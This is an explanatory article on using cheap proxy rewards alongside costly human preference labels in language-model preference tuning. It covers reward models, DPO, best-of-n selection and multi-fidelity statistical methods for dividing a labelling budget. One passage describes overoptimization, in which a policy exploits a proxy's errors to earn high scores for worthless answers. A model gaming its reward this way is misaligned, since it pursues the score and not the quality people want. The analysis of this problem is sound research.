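# Using cheap, imperfect reward signals alongside scarce human judgments in preference tuning

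## Preference tuning and its two kinds of feedback

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Chatbot developers do this late, after training the model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. They use comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because tact or tone has no single correct version to imitate. But a careful human judgment can take several minutes and cost more than a dollar, so developers add cheaper substitutes, such as another language model's judgments, and must then decide how much to trust them. Engineers have long faced the same problem with rough simulations and expensive ones, and they call their techniques for combining the two multi-fidelity methods.

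### From a comparison to a reward

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example of a comparison. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer proposes an apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The other proposes telling the professor that the student was busy. Someone marks the first as better, and that mark is a preference label. The label only ranks the two answers, so both may be bad.

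To get from such marks to a number, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modeling a fallible rater, who perceives each answer's true reward plus some random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities,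 so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

A reward model is a network that predicts $r(x,y)$. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the network to make people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

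Researchers used reward models early on to save money on human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents in video games and simulated robots, which need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Paying people to score all of it would have been too expensive, so they had contractors compare clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and used the model to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

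### Three ways to use the reward

The language model under training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before tuning. The standard objective rewards the policy for high-scoring answers and charges it for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

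The penalty is the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the tuned policy favours answers that the reference policy seldom gave. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores for those answers may be worthless.

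This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a prompt with two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. At $\beta = 1$ the tuned policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives almost nothing else. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ over all possible texts, so developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy a little towards the high scorers, again and again.

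Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on a file of labels, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

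$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. It doesn't include the source of the preference, so a label from a trained annotator and a label from a cheap program enter the formula in the same place with the same weight, unless the developer changes it.

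The third method leaves the model alone. In best-of-$n$ selection the reference policy writes $n$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. This too amounts to a new policy, and the customary formula for its distance from the old one is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 3.6 for $n = 100$. The formula is strictly an upper bound. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the true divergence levels off at $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $n$ becomes, while the formula keeps climbing. The gap arises when a model has few distinct answers to choose among: a model with two equally likely answers can do no more than always give the better one.

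### The cheap signals and their prices

A proxy reward is any cheap score that stands in for human judgment. Reward models are the oldest kind in this field. Another kind comes from AI judges, which are language models that read a prompt with two answers and pick one. Their choices are called AI labels. Anthropic popularized this practice in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which the judge chooses according to a written principle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, gave its AI judges up to eight example comparisons and nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators. A reward model trained on AI labels is a proxy for another proxy, because it approximates a judge that approximates a person.

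A rubric breaks the judgment into separate criteria. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces one for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are softer principles, such as engaging language. A judge scores the answer on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum of these scores, $\sum_k w_k s_k$.

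User behaviour is the cheapest feedback to collect, because users produce it anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a "Love" reaction, and tuned a policy on that prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety. Clicks and copied text can be used in the same way. However, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that these signals contain no definite negatives, because a user who does not copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have read it and left.

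(Mathematics and code often allow a different sort of reward, from a program that checks the result. Where the checker captures everything the developer wants, there is no human judgment to approximate.)

Lambert puts the price of a human preference in 2026 at about 1 dollar or more, sometimes above 10, and that of an AI label at less than 1 cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful comparison. It estimates 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human-labelled pair, counting only the annotators' pay, against 1.02 cents per synthetic pair in a helpfulness task and 1.94 cents in a summarization task. The cost ratio, meaning the price of a cheap query divided by the price of an expensive one, is roughly 1/130 for helpfulness and 1/67 for summarization.

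Banerjee and colleagues made a rough estimate of the cost of a human label by dividing the 60,000 dollars or more that an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples. The estimate is plausible given a separate measurement in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where annotators took 419 seconds on average to rank two long answers to a difficult question, or 1.40 dollars of work at 12 dollars an hour. The figure for the cheap labels is higher than it need be because it includes writing the conversations and then polling the judge 32 times per pair. The polling accounts for nearly all of the helpfulness bill. One vote costs about 0.03 cents, so a single human label costs as much as about 4,000 votes.

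Human and AI labels both cost less for simpler tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per human label and about 0.1 cent per AI label for detecting hate speech in short comments, a task that doesn't involve preferences. The ratio is still about 1/77. Rubric scores are similarly cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a 50-step training run with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt cost about 12 dollars in judge fees, or about a tenth of a cent per answer. Human preference data costs far more. Lambert describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars for six weeks of it as small, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches, which raises the cost of each usable label.

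Price would settle the matter if the two kinds of label differed only in how noisy they are. They differ in another way too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data the reverse. Noise averages out over many labels. Bias does not: if a judge favours long answers, a million of its labels will favour long answers. Repeated polling is no cure, because it makes the judge's opinion more stable without making it more correct. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, 92% of the judge's votes on a typical pair matched its own majority, which says nothing about whether a person would have agreed. They did check a second judge, the one that graded their finished models, against two people on 50 comparisons. It agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is respectable, but an agreement rate only counts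 the disagreements. It does not show whether they all lean one way. (Human labels have leanings of their own, so "low-bias" is itself only an approximation.)

### The engineer's version

To estimate the drag on a wing, a designer can run a flow simulation, which divides the surrounding air into small cells and solves the equations of motion across them. With a fine grid, one run might take days on a large computer. A coarse grid might take minutes, but its cells are too big to capture the smaller eddies, so the simulation gives the wrong drag, and running it again gives the same wrong result.

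*Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one that estimates a quantity with the accuracy the task requires. A low-fidelity model estimates the same quantity less accurately, usually with fewer resources. Fidelity therefore depends on the purpose. For example, a detailed simulation of a wing is high-fidelity if the designer has decided to accept its results, even though it only approximates the real wing. In this sense, careful human judgment is the high-fidelity source in preference tuning, and the proxy rewards are low-fidelity sources.

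The designer could replace the fine simulation with the coarse one. Many small teams do the equivalent when they tune entirely on AI labels. The result is then only as good as the less accurate source, and usually nobody knows how good that source is. Multi-fidelity methods keep using the more accurate source too, and Peherstorfer and colleagues sort these methods into three strategies.

The first, called adaptation, is to correct the less accurate source. The designer runs both simulations on a few wings, records the difference or ratio between the two drag values, and applies that correction to later coarse runs. Similarly, preference tuning can use a few human labels to learn where a reward model or judge is wrong.

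The second is fusion, which leaves both sources as they are and combines their outputs. The designer might average the drag over a handful of fine runs, then use thousands of coarse runs to cancel part of the sampling error in that average. The coarse drag serves as a control variate, an easy-to-compute correlated quantity that reduces the noise of a harder estimate without shifting its average.

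In filtering, the third strategy, results from the cheap source determine when to use the expensive one. The designer screens a thousand shapes on the coarse grid and runs the fine grid only on the promising ones, or only where the coarse result looks untrustworthy. Similarly, a developer can send annotators only the comparisons where the AI judge's verdict is uncertain.

### Estimating and searching

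Which strategy is safe depends on what the designer wants to find out. Suppose the wing is fixed, the wind varies in a known way, and the designer wants to know the average drag. This is an estimation problem, which Peherstorfer and colleagues call uncertainty propagation. The equivalent in preference tuning is to measure how good one policy's answers are on average, for instance how often careful readers would prefer them to those of last month's model. Because the policy stays fixed during the measurement, a pilot sample, a small set of items that both sources judge, comes from the same distribution as all the other items. What the designer learns from it about the proxy's errors therefore holds for the rest, up to sampling error.

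A designer may instead search for the wing with the least drag, or a developer for the best answer or the best policy. Each step of the search changes which wings or answers come up next. Liu and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of the error $\varepsilon(x,y)$, the gap between an answer's true value and the score that the reward model gives it. The average error is what matters for estimation, but a search depends on the error at the answers it selects, and it selects them *because* their scores are high, whether or not those scores are accurate.

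A proxy reward can estimate average quality accurately and still be a poor target for optimization. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a proxy is perfect except on 1% of the reference policy's answers, which are worthless but which it scores as 1, higher than any other answer's score. This proxy misstates the reference policy's average quality by only 0.01. But best-of-$n$ selection with the same proxy returns a worthless answer whenever the $n$ candidates include one, which happens 15% of the time at $n = 16$ and 63% of the time at $n = 100$. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it trains the policy to produce such answers more often, and only the KL penalty limits the effect. Overoptimization means training past the point where raising the proxy reward still improves the true reward.

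## Correlation and how to divide a fixed budget

A developer who wants to know how often careful readers prefer a new model's answers to those of last month's model could spend the whole budget on 1,000 human labels and average them. Adding an AI judge can give a more precise estimate for the same money. The gain in precision depends on the cost of a judge's verdict relative to a human label and on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

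### The control variate estimator

Let $h$ be the human label for a comparison, 1 if the reader prefers the new model and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the judge's score for the same comparison. The developer draws $N$ comparisons at random, has the judge score all of them, and pays people to label the first $n$. The plain estimate of the win rate is the human average, $\bar h_n$. The control variate estimate adds a correction to it:

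$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + \alpha\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n)$$

The bracket is the judge's average over all $N$ comparisons minus its average over the $n$ that people labelled. Say people prefer the new model in 58% of their batch, and the judge prefers it in 64% of that batch but in only 60% of all comparisons. The labelled batch probably favours the new model by chance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the correction lowers the estimate by two percentage points, to 56%.

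The judge can be badly wrong on average without harming this estimate. If it overstates every score by 0.1, both of its averages rise by 0.1 and the difference stays the same. The two averages have the same expected value however the judge scores, so the correction is zero on average and $\hat\mu$ is unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$. This holds only if the comparisons given to people are drawn at random. If annotators received the hardest comparisons, the two averages would differ systematically.

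Write $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_g$ for the standard deviations of the two scores and $\rho$ for their correlation. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\left(\alpha^2\sigma_g^2 - 2\alpha\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_g\right)$$

The term in $\alpha^2$ is noise that the correction brings in, and the term after it is noise that the correction cancels. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the best coefficient, which is the slope of the line that best predicts human labels from the judge's scores:

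$$\alpha^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_g}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\rho^2\right]$$

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance shrinks to about $1-\rho^2$ of its original value. This result is exact when the cheap source's mean is known. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (Qian, Kang and colleagues, 2024) derives that case first. Because the correlation is squared, weak judges help little. A correlation of 0.7 removes 49% of the variance, but 0.3 removes only 9%. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so a judge that reliably picked the answer people dislike would be as useful as one that picked the answer they like.

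The quantity being averaged need not be a win rate. It can also be a training loss.

### Dividing the money

More AI labels cancel more noise, but they use up money that could have bought human labels. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* (2016), found the best division. Their method, multifidelity Monte Carlo, handles any number of cheap sources, and Zanoni, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Improved multifidelity Monte Carlo estimators based on normalizing flows and dimensionality reduction*, write out the case of just one. Let $w$ be the cost ratio and $B$ the budget, counted in human labels, so that $B = n + wN$. The allocation rule is

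$$\frac{N}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{w\,(1-\rho^2)}}, \qquad n = \frac{B}{1 + w\,(N/n)}$$

and the variance, as a fraction of what the same budget would give if it all went on human labels, is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{human only}}} = \left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \sqrt{w\rho^2}\right)^2$$

Liang (2026) points out in *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* that, at the best division of the budget, the last dollar spent on each source reduces variance by the same amount. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one source to the other would reduce variance further.

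With a correlation of 0.7, a cost ratio of 0.01 and a budget that would buy 1,000 human labels, the rule gives $\sqrt{0.49/(0.01 \times 0.51)} \approx 9.8$ AI labels for each human one. The budget then buys about 911 human labels and 8,930 AI labels. The variance is $(0.714 + 0.07)^2 \approx 0.61$ times what 1,000 human labels alone would give, a reduction of 39%. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 1,630 of them. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 1.2.

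Nine-tenths of the money still goes to people, even though the judge is a hundred times cheaper. Cutting the price of AI labels to a tenth would bring the reduction to only 46%, and making them free would bring it to only 49%. Raising the correlation from 0.7 to 0.8 at the old price would bring it to 54%. A developer in this position should improve the judge's accuracy before lowering its price, and can often afford a more expensive judge.

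The cheap source pays at all only if the variance ratio is below 1, which rearranges to

$$\rho^2 > \frac{4w}{(1+w)^2} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad w < \frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

At a correlation of 0.7, an AI label must cost less than about 17% as much as a human one to be worth buying. (Zanoni and colleagues print $|\rho|$ instead of $\rho^2$ in the formula for this condition, which makes it look easier to meet than it is.) This condition needs to be checked separately, because the allocation rule gives a plausible mix of labels even when AI labels are a waste of money. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $w = 0.2$, it recommends 1.3 AI labels per human label, which gives 19% *more* variance than human labels alone.

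Developers often have several proxies, such as an AI judge and a small reward model. The general rule is to use the cheapest source on the most items and the most expensive on the fewest. How much an extra source helps depends on the sources already in use. In the worked example, adding a reward model that has a correlation of 0.5 with human judgments and costs a ten-thousandth as much as a human label increases the reduction from 39% to 41%. The reduction can't grow much further, because in this nested design the best proxy's $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ term stays in the formula whatever else the developer adds.

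Engineers have seen much larger gains from the same formulas because their substitutes correlate much better with what they replace. In the 2016 paper's bending-plate example, a machine-learned substitute has a correlation of 0.9976 with the full simulation and needs about four millionths of the computation, which together leave roughly 0.5% of the variance. Some engineering cases are less favourable, and Qian and colleagues mention applications with correlations as low as 0.38. It would be unrealistic to expect a hundredfold saving from an AI judge of human taste.

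### From agreement to correlation

Evaluations of AI judges usually report agreement, the share of comparisons on which the judge and a person pick the same answer. Under two assumptions, the conversion to correlation is simple. Let the labels be balanced, so that people prefer each model half the time, and let the errors be symmetric, so that the judge agrees with people at the same rate $a$ whichever model they prefer. Then $h$ and $g$ both have mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and both equal 1 with probability $a/2$. Their covariance is $a/2 - 1/4$, and dividing by 1/4 gives

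$$\rho = 2a - 1$$

A coin toss agrees with human labels half the time but has a correlation of zero. A judge with 75% agreement has a correlation of only 0.5, so it saves at most 25% of the human labels, even if it is free. Using it saves money only if its labels cost less than about 7% as much as human ones.

| Agreement | Correlation | Human labels saved if the judge is free | Budget saved at a cost ratio of 0.01 | Highest cost ratio at which the judge pays |
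|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 0% | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | 16% | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | 26% | 0.11 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% | 39% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | 54% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% | 72% | 0.39 |

In preference tuning, AI labels cost around a hundredth as much as human labels, which easily meets the threshold in the last column for any decent judge. Agreement limits the savings more than price does. At the 72% and 76% agreement that Banerjee and colleagues measured, using a judge could save at most 19% and 27% of the human labels, respectively, if the two assumptions held.

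Disagreement among people limits every judge. The 80% agreement between Banerjee and colleagues' two human raters corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. Now imagine a perfect judge that predicts exactly what share of readers would prefer each answer. It still can't predict which way a particular reader will go. Its squared correlation with one reader's label equals the correlation between two readers, so even this judge would save at most 60% of the labels. (Fifty comparisons are too few to take these figures literally.)

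Converting an agreement rate into a correlation overstates the correlation when one model wins most of the time. Suppose people prefer the new model in 95% of comparisons, and a judge picks it at random 95% of the time without reading the responses. The judge agrees with people on 90.5% of comparisons and its average matches theirs, yet the correlation is zero. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. A developer should therefore compute the correlation directly from items that both people and the judge have labelled, which takes no more data than computing the agreement rate.

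### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers mostly know this method as prediction-powered inference, a name that dates from a 2023 paper in *Science*. Its basic estimator takes the judge's average over a large set of comparisons and adds the average gap between human and judge on a small set that both have labelled:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j)$$

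Here $N$ counts only the comparisons without a human label. Regrouping the terms gives $\bar h_n$ plus the difference between two judge averages, which is the control variate estimator with $\alpha = 1$. The descriptions sound different because this one starts from the judge and corrects it with human labels, while the control variate estimate starts from the human labels.

Fixing the coefficient at 1 can lose the benefit of an informative judge. For the earlier judge with 75% agreement on balanced labels, the gap $h - g$ is nonzero on a quarter of the comparisons, so its variance is 0.25, the same as that of the human labels. The basic estimator therefore gains nothing from this judge, even with unlimited verdicts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the same verdicts remove 25% of the variance. Later versions of the method therefore choose the coefficient from the data, a step called power tuning. Replacing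 each verdict with the probability it implies, so that a vote for the new model scores 0.75 and a vote against it scores 0.25, achieves the same reduction.

Both kinds of estimate need new human labels for each model, because a judge's bias usually differs between models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how the bias depends on the true score. A judge that is right 75% of the time, on both true wins and true losses, will report a true win rate of 60% as 55%, and one of 70% as 60%. This moves both win rates towards 50% and halves the gap between the two models.

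An imperfect judge can even rank models in reverse order. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that marks test answers by comparing them with its own. A model that is strictly better than the judge loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong, so among such models the best gets the lowest mark. They demonstrated this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but scoring against its answers still reversed the order of a set of hypothetical models they built by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's errors.

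### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers most want help with their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit for this case. Each answer gets a true score of 0 or 1, the judge also gives 0 or 1, and people score a random subset. No unbiased estimator that uses only these scores has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best coefficient, so the judge can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model itself succeeds, then $\rho^2$ is at most 1/2. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

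A program that marked every answer "correct" would agree with the truth exactly as often as the model succeeds. The theorem therefore covers judges that agree with the truth no more often than that program does. Such judges can still be informative. For example, if a model fails on 10% of questions, a judge might flag every failure but also wrongly flag one correct answer for each failure. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time, the same as the program, and its squared correlation is 0.44. As failures become rarer, this judge's squared correlation rises towards 1/2.

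The condition is less often relevant for win rates. If two models are evenly matched, the new one's success rate is 50%, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem sets no limit. The earlier table still shows that a judge needs more than 85% agreement to save more than half the labels on balanced comparisons. The theorem matters when the new model wins most of the time, for example when it wins 80% of comparisons and the judge agrees with people on 78%.

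The paper's experiments suggest that savings above half are rare even where the theorem does not apply. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. It did not reach two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never passed it. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for the 70B model, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

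These models are all old now, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model under test, so it still applies when both improve together. An extension of the theorem shows that the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes only half as many errors as the model. That could happen where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) takes the second approach, fine-tuning the judge on human labels that a benchmark already has for older models, to raise its correlation before anyone pays for labels on a new pair.

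### Buying human labels at the right rate

The usual forms of prediction-powered inference take the numbers of human and AI labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, brought the prices in. The judge scores every item that arrives, and the developer buys a human label for it with probability $p$. Their best fixed probability is

$$p = \sqrt{w\,\frac{E}{\sigma_h^2 - E}}$$

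where $E$ is the average squared gap between the human label and the judge's score. If the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that people prefer the new model in 70% of the comparisons the judge scores 0.7, then $E = (1-\rho^2)\sigma_h^2$ and $p$ is just $n/N$ from the engineers' rule. In the worked example it comes to about 10%. When $E$ is too large the formula switches to buying a human label every time, but it switches late, for the same reason as before: it assumes that the developer pays for the judge in any case. The separate check on whether the judge pays is still necessary.

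The probability of sending an item to a person can also vary by item. The best rule makes this probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the item, up to a maximum of 1. An item with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to go to a person. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each correction by the probability that its item was sent to a person, so corrections on rarely checked items count for more. Varying the probability helps when the judge is both reliable on some items but not others and produces output that indicates which are which.

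Their main test estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The variable rule reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would have required. That looks better than anything Dorner and colleagues found, but both raters were AI models. The expensive one was a majority vote over ten answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict those votes. A model can presumably learn to imitate another model more closely than it can imitate people. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, the fixed rate beat human labels alone, but varying the rate added little because the judge's stated uncertainty was too uniform to show where it would fail.

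Developers who want a ranking also have to choose between a better judge and a better correction. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measures the share of the true top items that a ranking recovers with a given number of queries. In one test, correcting for the judge's biases raised this share from 0.50 to 0.61, and also choosing comparisons that would settle which items belong near the cutoff raised it to 0.82. Correcting a cheap judge cost less than using a frontier model for the same level of recovery.

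### Errors in the pilot sample

All these rules require a correlation that nobody knows in advance. The developer estimates it from a pilot sample, and the estimate can be far off. If the true agreement is 75% and the pilot has 100 comparisons, the observed agreement will usually fall between about 66% and 84%, which gives a correlation estimate between 0.33 and 0.67. The developer would then estimate that a free judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 11% if the correlation estimate is at the low end, or 45% if it is at the high end. The developer therefore can't tell whether the judge is nearly useless or nearly as good as Dorner and colleagues' limit allows.

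The 2016 paper argues that a small pilot is usually enough, because small errors in the correlation change the allocation only slightly. This also holds fairly well for AI judges. At a cost ratio of 0.01, a judge with a true correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 16% under the best plan. A developer who believed the correlation was 0.67, and set both the allocation and $\alpha$ accordingly, would still reduce the variance by 12%. One who believed it was 0.33 would reduce it by 13%.

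The loss is larger when a poor judge happens to do well in the pilot. If the true agreement is 60% and the pilot shows 75%, the same calculation leads to 10% more variance than human labels alone. Most of this increase comes from $\alpha$, which is set to 0.5 when it should be 0.2. Once $\alpha$ exceeds twice its best value, the correction adds more noise than it removes. The developer can recompute $\alpha$ after all the human labels are in, which introduces a slight bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows. This cuts the increase in variance to about 2%, which remains because part of the budget has already been spent on AI labels.

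If a developer tries ten prompts for the judge on the same 100 comparisons and keeps the one that agrees most often with people, its measured agreement is likely to be inflated by luck. If all ten truly agree with people 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the winner will show about 82% agreement. Testing the winning prompt on new human-labeled comparisons removes this bias.

The pilot also costs money. If a developer spends 200 of the 1,000 human labels on a pilot and then discards them, the 39% reduction in the worked example shrinks to 23%. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5% worse than ignoring the judge. The pilot labels should therefore count towards the final estimate. Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest*, found that reusing them lowered the error in their simulations.

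Reusing pilot labels can't make up for a pilot that is larger than the whole task requires. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no settings to borrow, they bought expensive labels for the first 200 items. Accuracy improved less than in the Chatbot Arena result above, which used settings borrowed from comparisons between other models, because the pilot was large relative to the task. Estimating a win rate with an average error of five points takes at most 100 labels, so a pilot of 200 would have overshot that target before the allocation rule came into play. Borrowed settings may be wrong for the new pair of models, but they affect only how the budget is spent. The estimate remains unbiased because it still uses human labels from the new pair.

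Judges close to chance require larger pilots, as do methods that estimate many quantities. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* studies a correction that works backwards from the judge's error rates. The number of human labels needed for it to reliably reduce bias grows roughly as $2q/(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the judge's accuracy. That is 6 labels at 75% accuracy and 110 at 55%, and a precise answer takes many more. Dai and colleagues review engineering methods that must learn many correlations at once. With 21 outputs and 100 pilot runs, one such method was already unstable, and others did worse than using the expensive source alone because they had fitted chance patterns in the pilot. A developer with a dozen rubric scores and a hundred human labels faces much the same problem, and would do better to combine the scores into one proxy beforehand.

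A correlation also belongs to the answers it came from, so a pilot on one policy's answers may not hold for the next policy.

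## Error bounds, uncertainty and the choice of the next query

A designer looking for the best wing must decide before each simulation which wing to try and whether to use the coarse grid or the fine one. A correlation from a pilot sample is not enough to make either decision, because it covers all wings and the designer needs to know how far to trust the coarse simulation on the few that might be the best. Search methods therefore estimate the uncertainty for each candidate separately and update the estimates after every run.

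### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimization

To say anything about a wing that nobody has simulated yet, the designer must assume that similar wings perform similarly. The usual way to do this is with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets the covariance between the values at two points. One common kernel is

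$$k(x,x') = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Wings much closer together than $h$ then have almost the same score, and a run on one wing tells the designer almost nothing about a wing many times $h$ away. After some runs with results $\mathbf{y}$, the prediction at a new point $x$ is normal, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K+\eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K+\eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x$$

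where $K$ holds the covariances among the tested points, $\mathbf{k}_x$ those between $x$ and the tested points, and $\eta^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose a single noiseless run comes out 2 points above the prior average. A wing whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested one then has an expected score 1.6 points above average, and its standard deviation falls to 60% of what it was.

Bayesian optimization repeatedly fits a Gaussian process, uses it to choose the next point, and runs the experiment there. GP-UCB, a popular rule for choosing the point, picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu(x) + \beta^{1/2}\sigma(x)$. A point can have a high bound because its predicted mean $\mu(x)$ is high or because its standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ is large, and $\beta$ sets how much the uncertainty counts.

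### A known limit on the cheap source's error

Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, extended this rule to several sources and called the result MF-GP-UCB. They assume that the designer knows a number $\zeta$ which the gap between the two sources never exceeds, at any point:

$$|f_{\text{hi}}(x) - f_{\text{lo}}(x)| \le \zeta \quad \text{for all } x$$

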